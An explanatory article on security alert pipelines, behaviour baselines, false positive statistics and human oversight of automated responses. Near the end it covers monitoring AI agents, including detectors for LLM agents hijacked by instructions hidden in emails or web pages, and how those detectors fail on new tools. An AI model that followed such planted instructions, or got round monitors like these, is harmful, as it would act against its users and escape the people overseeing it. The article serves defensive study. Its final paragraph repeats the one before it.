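# Automated security alerts and models of user behaviour: false positives, accountability and human oversight

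## What is a security alert, and at which points can a person be left out?

A security alert is a notice from monitoring software that some activity on a computer, an account or a network may be an attack or misuse. In large organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) reviews these alerts and responds to attacks. Fixed rules trigger some alerts. Statistical models of how an organisation's people and machines usually behave trigger others, for example when somebody works at an odd hour or opens far more files than usual. Vendors call this modelling software user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA).

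In principle, a person used to read each alert and decide what to do about it. Software now also closes alerts, locks accounts and adjusts its own detection settings, sometimes before anyone has looked. How much this matters depends on how often the software is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do and whether anyone can correct them. These differ at each step between an event and its consequences.

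### From log entry to response

In a hypothetical case, somebody signs in to an employee's account at 03:00 head-office time from a country where the employee has never worked, and downloads 400 files from the company's cloud storage.

The sign-in service logs the account name, the time, the network (IP) address and some details of the device and browser. The storage service writes one log entry per file, so a single click on a large folder can create 400 entries. Neither log records who was at the keyboard, which is what the company most wants to know. Even the country is inferred from the IP address, and this fails if the employee connects through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a computer somewhere else.

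Both logs then go to the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs and alerts in one searchable place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide for practitioners, describes how much can go wrong at this stage. One log may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and somebody has to reconcile the labels before the system can connect the records. Time zones also have to be reconciled, because 03:00 at head office may be mid-morning where the employee is. If a company collects logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers (the machines that check sign-ins on many office networks), the SIEM will miss events on the other two.

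Software can turn log entries into an alert by comparing them with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Signatures are easy to write and quick to apply, but they have nothing to match in this case, because a valid password and an ordinary download look the same whoever is responsible. They can also match harmless text. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One practitioner had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The SOC could not switch the signature off, since real attacks would match it too.

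Anomaly detection compares new activity with a baseline, a learned description of what is normal, and flags departures from it. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that people who break into a system use it abnormally, so software could find them by checking audit records against statistical profiles of past behaviour. Her model was not specific to any system or type of attack, so in principle it could catch methods that nobody had seen before.

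Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes a current product that spends seven days learning before it raises the full range of alerts. It then compares each session with the past month's activity, using more than 30 risk indicators, including location, device and rate of activity. It has detections for sign-ins from an infrequent country and for unusual downloads, so the 03:00 session could set off both. Whether it does depends partly on whose history forms the baseline, and Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on this. In the policy guide, the country alert responds to a place that *the user* has not visited recently, but in *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, it responds to a place that *no user in the organisation* has visited recently. If the second description is right, a colleague's business trip to the same country last month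 could prevent the employee's sign-in from raising an alert.

Systems of this kind typically produce an anomaly score, which measures how unusual an event was compared with the baseline. The score is not the probability that the event was an attack, and harmless activity, such as working while on a business trip, can also score high.

If an alert does appear, someone has to triage it, which means deciding whether to dismiss it or pass it on for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work is usually divided. Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 passes up, and Tier 3 analysts search for attacks that no alert has caught. The Tier 1 analyst in the example needs facts that are not in the logs, such as whether the employee is travelling.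 Analysts often lack such facts. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed one analyst who had investigated a surge of strange network traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned to the SOC.

The response may be a phone call or something much more forceful. If an unusual download turns out not to be the work of the legitimate user, Microsoft advises the analyst to suspend the user, mark the account as compromised and reset the password. A second type of software, security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), can take such steps itself by following a "playbook", a prepared list of actions for a given type of event. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the examples of quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. A step that software takes without prior human approval is an automated response.

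### Right and wrong alerts

If a thief has the employee's password, the alert is a true positive. If no alert appears in that case, or an analyst or a program dismisses it, the result is a false negative. If the employee is instead abroad for a conference and wants the files for a meeting, the alert is a false positive because it flags harmless activity as an attack.

Analysts often distinguish benign triggers from other false positives. A benign trigger is an alert whose rule or model matched correctly although the activity was legitimate. One analyst in Alahmadi and colleagues' study gave the example of a signature for outdated versions of Java, which fired constantly and correctly because many companies run outdated Java and have decided to tolerate it. An alert with no real security-related event behind it is a different kind of failure and needs a different fix.

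The distinction is harder to apply to anomaly detection. A model that flags 400 harmless downloads as unusual has still detected unusual activity, so nearly every false positive could count as a benign trigger. Microsoft's guide does not resolve this. It classes an alert on a known traveller as a "benign true positive" and an alert on a legitimate but unusually large download as a "false positive", though in both cases the software has correctly detected a departure from the baseline. The company could therefore count one alert from the conference trip as a benign true positive and another as a false positive.

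Such choices matter when people quote percentages. The table gives invented counts for a month in which a company's software examined 10,000 user sessions, ten of which were attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 72 | 9,918 | 9,990 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the software flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 72 of 9,990, or about 0.7%. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The false alert share is the remaining 90%. Most alerts are false despite the low false positive rate because harmless sessions outnumber attacks by 9,990 to 10.

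Industry reports often call the false alert share the "false positive rate", and a reader who takes that label literally will conclude that the software flags nine in ten harmless sessions. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is only one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, and the researchers attribute most of those alarms to benign triggers rather than to faulty tools. If 60 of the 72 false positives in the table were benign triggers, a vendor who did not count them as false could report a false alert share of 15% instead of 90%.

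The term "true positive rate" is also used inconsistently. *How do you reduce false positives in SOC operations?*, a guide from the security company Expel, uses it for the share of alerts that are genuine. In statistics, that share is called precision, and "true positive rate" means recall. In the table, precision is 10% and recall is 80%. The guide also suggests that providers who cut false positives by 66% or more leave analysts with mostly real threats. In the table, a 66% cut would leave about 24 false alerts beside the 8 true ones, so three in four alerts would still be false.

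Academic and official definitions of the false positive rate vary too. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious, so an analyst who wrongly escalated 9 of the 72 harmless alerts would have a rate of 12.5%. NIST (2003), the US standards institute, measured false alarms over a period of time, which would give a rate of 72 a month. A percentage is therefore of little use for comparing products unless its denominator is given.

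### Four decisions

A person or an automated system decides whether to raise an alert, whether to dismiss it and whether to act on it between the 400 downloads and a locked account. A further decision, to change the model or its threshold, affects every later session. A person can be left out of any one of these decisions while taking part in the others.

With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each step before it takes effect. With a human *on the loop*, software acts while a person watches and can reverse its actions. With a human *out of the loop*, software acts unsupervised. These terms apply to the example as follows.

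| Decision | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | An analyst reads the logs and reports the session | Software sorts the sessions; an analyst checks those it passed over and can add an alert | Software sorts the sessions; nobody checks those it passed over |
| Dismiss it | An analyst closes the alert after ringing the employee | Software closes the alert; an analyst reviews closed alerts and can reopen them | Software removes the alert before it reaches anyone's queue |
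| Act on it | An analyst approves the lock on the account | Software locks the account; an analyst on duty can unlock it | Software locks the account; the employee finds out in the morning |
| Change the model | An engineer approves a new download threshold | Software moves the threshold and notifies an engineer, who can restore it | Software moves the threshold and notifies nobody |

Software already makes most decisions to raise an alert without a person. Ndichu and colleagues note that a large company's SIEM may take in tens of billions of events a day, too many for people to check individually. Human judgement enters earlier, through the rules and exclusions that staff write, which can be imprecise. A company using the Microsoft product can exempt a frequent traveller from the country alert, but Microsoft warns that the software will not then treat that user as a threat under that policy,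 so a thief with the traveller's password gets the same exemption. Microsoft also lists infrequent-country activity and mass downloads among its "behaviors", low-fidelity detections that may not meet the standard for an alert but can help an investigator later. The 03:00 session might therefore be recorded without entering an analyst's queue.

Ndichu and colleagues distinguish dismissing an alert from never raising it. A filter removes alerts that already exist and leaves the detection software unchanged, while a higher detection threshold prevents alerts from arising. Filtering is better for anyone who later wants to check the decision, provided that the company keeps the removed alerts. Without that record, a wrong dismissal tends to stay hidden, because the culprit has no reason to report it. In the survey that Alahmadi and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, 18 of 20 practitioners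 agreed that automated systems alone cannot carry out detection and preliminary analysis. But only two of the 20 reported using tools based on machine learning, so the answers reflect experience with an older generation of software.

A wrong action is more visible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake regular user behaviour for an incident, isolate the system and disrupt services. Many SOCs keep a person in the loop because they fear this, but that person may fail to act or lack the authority to do so. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that before the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, a new detection tool flagged the attackers' malware. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but staff had disabled that function. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. In another case,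 an analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks told the researchers that his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications.

Changing the model attracts less notice than locking an account, although it can alter thousands of later decisions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats tuning as continuous work for skilled staff, and Microsoft describes how customers can do it with filters, thresholds and suppressions. Since June 2025, though, Microsoft has been moving its anomaly policies to a model that adapts its detection logic automatically, with no action required from the customer. Microsoft's engineers may well review those changes, but the customer's SOC does not have to approve them. The same 400 downloads could therefore raise an alert one month and not the next without anyone at the customer's company having decided on the change.

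"Autonomous" can refer to any combination of these arrangements, and the same numbered level of autonomy can mean different things on different scales. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels, from manual work to level 4, which is fully autonomous with the human out of the loop. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI tools for cybersecurity, has six levels, adapted from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Its level 4 systems handle a whole security assessment with minimal intervention but still require human oversight. Only level 5, which the guide presents as an aspiration, does without people.

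*CAI Fluency* also reserves the word "autonomy" for software that adapts its behaviour, and uses "automation" for software that carries out predefined tasks. By that definition, a fixed playbook that locks the employee's account at 03:00, with nobody on duty, is only automated. An AI agent that works out its own response has more autonomy, even though it needs an analyst's approval to lock the account and the playbook does not.

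## How does a model learn what users and networks normally do?

The simplest baseline is a count, such as the number of files an employee downloads each day. Software works out the usual number and how much it varies, then measures how far a new day's count departs from that pattern. Other models compare the employee with colleagues, look at the order of events or learn which people tend to open which files. Each model turns activity into an anomaly score, and somebody has to choose how high the score must be to raise an alert.

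### Counts and a person's own past

Suppose the employee who downloaded 400 files at 03:00 normally downloads a mean of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 15. The download then lies

(400 − 40) / 15 = 24

standard deviations above the mean. If daily counts followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a day like this would turn up about once in 10¹²⁷ days. An analyst who took that figure at face value would lock the account at once.

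File downloads do not follow a bell curve, though. Most days are light, and every so often somebody copies an entire project folder. A common remedy is to use the logarithm of the count, so that the model measures ratios instead of differences. If the employee's median day has 35 downloads and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.7, the same day lies

ln(400 / 35) / 0.7 ≈ 3.5

standard deviations out. The chance of a day at least that busy is about 1 in 4,000. In a company of 10,000 staff whose downloads all vary in this way, two or three people would have such a day every day without any attack.

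The two sets of numbers describe slightly different employees, because the log-scale figures allow for busier days. The log-scale figures correspond to an ordinary mean of about 45 files and a standard deviation of about 36. Even with that mean and spread, a bell curve would put 400 files ten standard deviations above the mean, which effectively never happens. How alarming the download looks therefore depends heavily on the distribution the model's designer assumed.

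The threshold is a separate choice. If the company raises an alert at 3 standard deviations on the log scale, the employee triggers one at 286 files, and harmless activity across the company produces 13 or 14 alerts a day. A threshold of 3.5 cuts this to two or three, but the employee can then download 405 files without an alert, and the 03:00 session does not trigger one either. Vendors often set the threshold for their customers, and they do not always choose fewer alerts. Microsoft acknowledges that it historically tuned one detection for stolen sign-in tokens to be noisier than others.

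The length of the history also matters. Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM with built-in UEBA, compiles a new baseline each time one is needed, and Microsoft lists a separate lookback period for each check. A country counts as new for a user who has not connected from it in 90 days, so an employee who visits a foreign office every four months would look like a first-time visitor on every trip. A file or other resource counts as new after 180 days. The check for whether something is uncommon for the user covers only ten days.

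A baseline also covers only the activity recorded in the logs used to build it. Sentinel's model for detecting excessive downloads trains on each user's previous 14 days, but Microsoft lists logs from only one brand of VPN as its data source. Files that an employee downloads from cloud storage without that VPN are not counted.

### Colleagues and first-time access

An employee's own history is not enough to tell whether a new activity is odd. If an employee opens a folder for the first time, but half the team opened it last week, the employee has probably joined a project. Sentinel therefore runs many of its checks three times, comparing the activity with the employee's own past behaviour, that of their peers and that of the whole organisation.

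Sentinel identifies a user's peers by shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors, and keeps the 20 closest matches. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, it gives small groups more weight than large ones, using a formula from text search called TF-IDF. In the standard version, a group's weight is the logarithm of total staff divided by group size. In a company of 10,000, a shared five-person project group would have a weight of ln(2,000), or about 7.6, a 500-person department about 3.0 and an all-staff mailing list zero.

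Comparing users with their peers is most useful for first-time access alerts, which many UEBA products raise when someone opens a server or application for the first time. Lin (2017), in *First-time Access to an Asset*, calls it an "open secret" among practitioners that these alerts produce many false positives. Lin, who is chief data scientist at Exabeam, which sells UEBA software, describes a remedy in *Sharpening First-Time Access Alerts for Insider Threat Detection* (2022).

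The remedy is a recommender system, the kind of model that online shops use to suggest products. It uses records of who has used which machines, along with each person's department and security groups, to predict how likely a person is to use a given machine. When someone accesses a machine for the first time, the software checks the prediction and suppresses the alert if the access was likely. For people with very little history, the model has too little data to predict from, so the software keeps their alerts.

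Lin tested this on alerts from real logs, treating them all as harmless. When set to suppress about half of these alerts, the model kept nearly 100% of the simulated attacks for three of four types of access. It kept about 90% for the fourth type, programs that users run on their own computers, perhaps because attackers and ordinary users run many of the same programs.

However, the simulated attacks were easy to detect. Lin created them by, for example, pairing users with machines that neither they nor their peers had ever used, which the model treats as unexpected. The test supports the claim that peer data can remove many false positives, but it shows little about how the model would handle a thief who takes what the victim's own team uses.

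### The order of events

Some models, called sequence models, learn which event usually follows another instead of tracking totals. Suppose that after an employee signs in and opens a folder, the next event is opening a file 70% of the time, downloading a file 25% of the time and sharing the folder outside the company 0.1% of the time. A sequence model would raise an alert when the folder was shared outside the company, even if this happened only once and involved a single folder.

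In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a model of this type in a simulated company of 200 people and 343 devices, which logged about 415,000 events a day. The model compared each event with those likely to follow the previous two. It caught most cases of "impossible travel", in which one account signs in from two distant places too close together in time. It had no information about time or distance, but detected these cases from unusual sequences of event types. It also produced 14,000 false positives a day.

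Sequence models often record the type of action but not what the user acted on. Opening and downloading the canteen menu then looks the same as opening and downloading an unreleased product design.

### Network traffic

Models of network behaviour usually learn from flow records, each of which summarises one exchange between two machines. A record lists the machines' addresses, the protocol, the duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, but not the content. This kind of monitoring therefore works even when traffic is encrypted, but a flow record cannot show whether 2 gigabytes of outgoing data were holiday videos or a customer database.

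An isolation forest looks for flows that are easy to separate from the rest. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits the flows at a random cut-off on a randomly chosen feature, such as bytes sent, until every flow is on its own. A typical flow resembles many others and takes many splits to isolate, while an unusual one takes few. The usual score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the flow's average number of splits across the trees and c is the average expected for the sample size, about 10 for 256 flows. In a sample of that size, a flow that averages ten splits scores about 0.5, and one that averages four scores about 0.76.

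An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. It might compress 20 features of a flow into five numbers, for example. After training on normal traffic, it reconstructs normal flows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. Engineers often set the alert threshold at a high percentile of the errors on normal traffic. On a network with 5 million flows a day, a threshold at the 99.9th percentile would produce about 5,000 daily alerts from normal traffic alone.

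Other traffic models look for one specific pattern. Malware often contacts its operator at regular intervals, which analysts call beaconing. Sentinel measures the gaps between successive connections from one address to another and calculates what share of the day's connections follow a regular rhythm, but plenty of legitimate software also checks for updates every few minutes. Two related detections looked for domain names that malware had generated at random, but Microsoft discontinued both on 8 March 2026 because their results were low quality.

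Normal traffic also varies with the time of day. On Canale's simulated network, backup traffic between 01:00 and 04:30 was about 30 times its daytime level. A volume baseline that ignored the time of day detected only 2 of 14 attacks that copied unusual amounts of data between sites, and backups triggered all ten of its false alerts. A baseline that compared each hour with the same hour on earlier days detected 7 of the 14 and raised no false alerts. Canale designed these baselines after noticing that earlier versions had missed such attacks, so the result shows that a targeted fix worked on this network, but it may not work on others.

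Companies that shield websites from automated abuse score each web request instead of each flow. Their models use features such as the request's headers, the network it came from and the pace of recent requests to estimate whether a person or a program sent it. Cloudflare, whose bot model played a part in a large outage in November 2025, scores requests from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), and website owners decide which scores to block. Automated requests are not always hostile. Most sites want search engines to visit them, and a shop may be glad to serve an AI agent that is buying something for a customer.

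### Combining weak scores

None of these methods performed well alone in Canale's simulation. Its isolation forest used hourly summaries of what each person, device or service did, not network flows.

| Method | Attacks found | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Each account's or device's own history | 56% | 317 |
| Order of events | 58% | 14,000 |
| Isolation forest | 36% | 270 |
| Own history and ordinary rules, combined | 62% | 30 |

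The combined method keeps a running risk, r, for each person or device. Each new signal has a weight, w, between 0 and 1, and raises the risk to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). The risk halves every six hours, and an alert requires a risk of at least 0.7.

Suppose the sign-in from a new country and the 400 downloads each have a weight of 0.5. The sign-in raises the employee's risk from 0 to 0.5, which is too low to trigger an alert. If the downloads follow at once, the risk reaches 0.75 and the software raises an alert. If they follow six hours later, the sign-in's contribution has fallen to 0.25 and the total reaches only about 0.63, so the software misses a thief who waits between the two steps.

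Signals that fire often also count for less. In the version Canale recommends, a rule that fires ten times a day counts half as much as one that rarely fires. This seems to matter a great deal. When Canale allowed only ten false positives a day, own-history baselines found 7% of attacks, and the combined method found 49%.

These are best-case figures, because the simulation recorded every layer of the company's systems and linked the records correctly. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods only once detected the testers who had played attackers within the same limit.

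### Google's Facade

Counting downloads is of little use against a thief who wants one document, because a single download is normal. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Google has used since 2018 to judge each access individually. It is meant to detect employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or tricked an employee.

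Facade describes the person (the "context") and the resource (the "action") separately. The context consists mainly of coworkers who share the person's meetings, code reviews, managers or cost centre. The action is a weighted list of the people who have used the resource before. If Ana has opened a document six times and Ben twice, Facade represents the document as "Ana 0.75, Ben 0.25". It ignores the document's content and doesn't distinguish between viewing the document and sharing it.

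Neural networks called towers then convert each description into an embedding, a list of numbers. One tower handles contexts, and each type of resource (documents, database tables and internal web requests) has its own tower. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the context and resource embeddings, which equals one minus their dot product because Facade scales every embedding to length one.

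If each list had only two numbers, a context of (0.6, 0.8) and an action of (0.8, 0.6) would have a dot product of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04, so the access would look ordinary. An action of (1, 0) would be 0.4 from the same context and would look more unusual. The embeddings contain no negative numbers, so every score falls between 0 and 1.

Google needs examples of suspicious accesses to train the towers but has very few, so it creates them from a year of ordinary logs, assuming that nearly everything in those logs is benign. If an engineer opened a design document and an accountant opened a budget, the software also pairs the engineer with the budget and the accountant with the design document. Training moves the embeddings of real pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart, using ten mismatched pairs for each real one.

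Some mismatched pairs are harmless, for example when both people belong to the same team. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that with unlimited data these errors do not matter. An ideal model trained in this way ranks events by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action and context) / (P(action) × P(context))

A lower lift gives a higher anomaly score. Suppose a document accounts for 1 in 1 million accesses across the company. If it accounts for 1 in 10,000 accesses by people with a particular context, the lift is 100 and the access is unremarkable. If it accounts for 1 in 100 million accesses by people in another department, the lift is 0.01 and the anomaly score is much higher. Rarity alone does not raise the score, which should spare employees with unusual jobs from constant suspicion.

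One of two further steps to reduce the number of alerts is common event filtering, which discards a high-scoring event if other people with similar coworkers did something similar at about the same time, since they probably shared a business reason. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to compromise several people at once. That is reasonable when the attacker uses stolen passwords, but less so when colleagues collude. In tests, filtering cut the false positive rate for internal web requests by a factor of more than 20 at the strictest thresholds, but made no noticeable difference for documents.

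Facade also groups each person's actions over a week into clusters of similar ones and adds up the highest score from each cluster. If the 400 files all belong to one unfamiliar project and score 0.6 each, a plain sum would be 240, but the clustered total could be 0.6. Someone who looked into five unrelated projects at 0.6 each would score 3. Facade is therefore better suited to finding people who snoop through unrelated projects than people who copy one large folder.

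To test Facade, Google asked 15 full-time employees to act as attackers for two weeks. They looked for sensitive information outside their own work on one of four subjects, such as an unreleased hardware product or undisclosed security flaws. They chose their own methods and used the access they already had. Investigators later matched their activity to 980 events in Facade's records. The model had trained on a year of logs that ended 90 days before the exercise.

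Fewer than 0.0003% of all events scored higher than the best-ranked attack event. Google logs around 10 billion events a year even after removing repetition, or about 27 million a day, so checking the top 0.0003% would mean reading about 80 events a day. The other 979 attack events ranked lower. If analysts read the top-scoring one in 100,000 events, they would find four attack events, all from the search for the hardware product. If they read the top one in 10,000, they would find almost 10% of the attack events aimed at that product and at least one for three of the four subjects. That would mean reading more than 2,700 events a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues consider too much to review.

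Grouping makes the workload manageable. In this part of the test, analysts who investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, skipping anyone they had investigated in the past week, would have found 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers. The paper claims a false positive rate below 0.01% because ten people a day is less than 0.01% of a workforce of more than 100,000.

Google accepts low recall in exchange for this low error rate. At ten audits a day, 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers went undetected. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and argue that a system with more false positives would give analysts more alerts than they could handle. They also assume that an analyst who investigates an attacker always recognises the attack, so real recall could be lower.

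Even so, this evidence is stronger than most in the field, because real people attacked a real company amid its ordinary activity. Simpler ways of grouping, such as taking each person's average or highest score, needed far more audits for similar results. Google also reports that Facade found several unsuspected malicious events within weeks of its introduction. But Google cannot release its logs, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

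### When normal behaviour changes

People change jobs, teams and habits, so a baseline that reflects last month can be wrong today, a problem engineers call drift. In Canale's simulation, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised the daily false positives of own-history baselines from 317 to 393. Those of the combined method rose only from 30 to 35, because one new activity was rarely enough to trigger an alert.

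New staff have no past activity for a model to compare with. According to Skyhigh Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies*, the company's product needs 30 days of activity from a new user and generates no anomalies for that user in the meantime. A thief who takes over a new employee's account in the first week would therefore have several weeks without this protection. After the first 30 days, the product refreshes its thresholds every two months.

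Facade has less trouble with both problems because it models relationships instead of individual habits. When somebody changes teams, the daily update of their coworkers changes the context, and the towers need no retraining. Kantchelian and colleagues tested a model whose training data ended a year before the attack exercise. At false positive rates below 1 in 10,000, it performed about as well as models trained on more recent data.

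Frequent updates solve drift for count-based models, but they also let an attacker gradually change what the software treats as normal. Suppose a thief starts at the employee's usual 35 files a day and downloads 10% more each day. After 26 days, the daily count passes 400. But if the baseline covers the previous 14 days, each day's count is only about twice the typical count in that window. That is about one standard deviation on the log scale from the earlier example, too small a difference to trigger an alert at any sensible threshold.

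The logs may also contain attack activity when training begins. To measure how this affects detection, Kantchelian and colleagues copied the 980 attack events into Facade's training data and labelled them as normal. With up to four copies, the model still detected some of the attack at one audit per 100,000 events. With up to 16, detecting some of it required one audit per 10,000 events. With 256 or more, the model performed worse than random selection.

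This is reassuring for a single past attack that nobody noticed, but much less so for misuse that has gone on for years. An employee can also lower the score for one document by opening it repeatedly, because each visit adds the employee to the list of usual readers. The first visit still scores high, so a company that reviews alerts promptly keeps some protection.

Better training data would not help with misuse that looks like ordinary work. An engineer who sells the designs she works on every day opens the files her job requires, with her usual colleagues and at her usual times. Kantchelian and colleagues call this Facade's main limitation and write that Google relies on other defences against it. Facade would also be unlikely to flag the downloads of the thief at 03:00 if he took only files that the employee's team uses, although the sign-in might raise an alert.

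### Accounts without colleagues

Many accounts are service accounts, which belong to no person and let one program sign in to another, for example to run a nightly backup. Facade cannot describe these accounts because they have no meetings or manager on record, and the Facade paper treats this as an unsolved problem.

In Canale's results, baselines found 57% of the simulated attacks by or through people but only 38% of those that involved non-human accounts, even though such accounts might seem easier to model because, for example, a backup program does the same thing every night. The difference may be partly due to the choice of attacks, some of which involved volumes of data that the baselines did not measure.

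AI agents, programs built on language models that choose their own steps and call software tools, are even harder to model. One agent may book travel in the morning and edit code in the afternoon because two users asked for different things. Microsoft's identity service now offers baselines for agents and flags an agent that uses unfamiliar resources, signs in more often than usual or tries to reach something it has no permission for. All of these detections currently run offline, after the event, so they can limit damage but cannot stop the first harmful action.

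Such a baseline also requires the company to know that the agent exists. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) examines how to recognise agents that employees have installed without permission. One rule flags any program, regardless of product name, that runs code, has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell, either directly or through other programs. This can catch agents that are not on any list, but an ordinary installation script could have the same features.

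*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes TraceAegis, a system that uses learned templates to model what a known agent does and compares each run with them. It performs well in its designers' tests but needs labelled templates for every scenario, which are difficult to provide if users keep inventing new tasks. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates detectors that use explicit signals in the logs from monitors that compare an agent's behaviour with its task.

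Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, compared both approaches for detecting agents that had followed an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or web page. Several of their detectors learned from labelled examples of normal and hijacked sessions, using inputs such as which tools the agent called, in what order and how long the session lasted. Labelled examples should make the task easier than it is for a pure baseline, which learns from normal activity alone.

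The detectors worked acceptably on familiar tools but badly on new ones. A sequence model wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when all the tools had appeared in its training data. Hiding the tools' names, so that every tool looked new, raised this rate to 74%. Hiding some names during training prevented most of this increase. But no detector trained on one collection of sessions did better than chance on another, partly because the detectors had learned quirks of how the first collection was made.

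A monitor called AlignmentCheck, which has no baseline, did much better on the second collection. It uses a language model to read the user's request and the agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The request provides the context that makes an action look ordinary or strange, as coworkers do in Facade. Given one hijacked and one harmless session from that collection, the monitor ranked the hijacked one as more suspicious about 93% of the time.

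Most of the system's alerts would still be false if 2% of sessions were hijacked. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be about 10% with Llama 3.3, an open model, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the first collection, which included harmless sessions designed to look suspicious, precision was 7% with Llama and 5% with Claude.

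## Why are most alerts false even when the model is accurate?

Ordinary activity outnumbers attacks so heavily that a detector can be right about 99.9% of events and still raise more than a thousand false alerts for every true one. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the main limit on a detector's performance is therefore its false positive rate, rather than the share of attacks it catches.

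His first example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick. People who guess 99% have ignored the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

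### The arithmetic of rare attacks

For security alerts, the base rate (b) is the share of events that are attacks. Bayes' rule combines it with recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) to give precision, the share of alerts that are true:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of all events that are attacks and raise an alert. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless but also raise an alert.

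Suppose a company logs 10 million events a day, ten of which are attacks, and its software has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Then

precision = (0.000001 × 0.9) / (0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0009

or 0.09%. The company gets nine true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones. The software classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.9999% correctly, so accuracy is a useless measure here.

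The alerts still carry a lot of information. The software is 900 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless event, so an alert raises the odds of an attack from about 1 in a million to about 900 in a million.

Better recall would barely help. If the software caught all ten attacks, precision would rise from 0.09% to 0.10%. A lower false positive rate helps far more:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 90% recall |
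|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 47% |

For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate has to fall to 0.9 in a million. Google's Facade reaches rates of this order only by missing most attacks.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are where a company uses the software. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 10% of alerts were true even though the false positive rate was seven times as high as this one, because 1 session in 1,000 was an attack. The precision a vendor quotes from one customer's network therefore partly reflects how often that customer is attacked.

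Axelsson assumed a much smaller site, with a couple of dozen users, and a million log records and two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion left traces in ten records. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be true at perfect recall, and 58% at a more realistic recall of 70%. He doubted that detectors could achieve such a low false positive rate while still catching half or more of the attacks. He wrote that with 100 false alarms and two true ones a day, "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

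### Why laboratory scores look better

The formula assumes the false positive rate is known, but a rate measured in a laboratory often does not hold in a real network. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined this problem in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asking why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions when it had succeeded in other fields.

In "Outside the Closed World" (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding something new. They also described a "semantic gap" in anomaly detection. The detector finds departures from normal activity, but the analyst needs to know whether they are attacks. Harmless departures are common because real networks are so varied.

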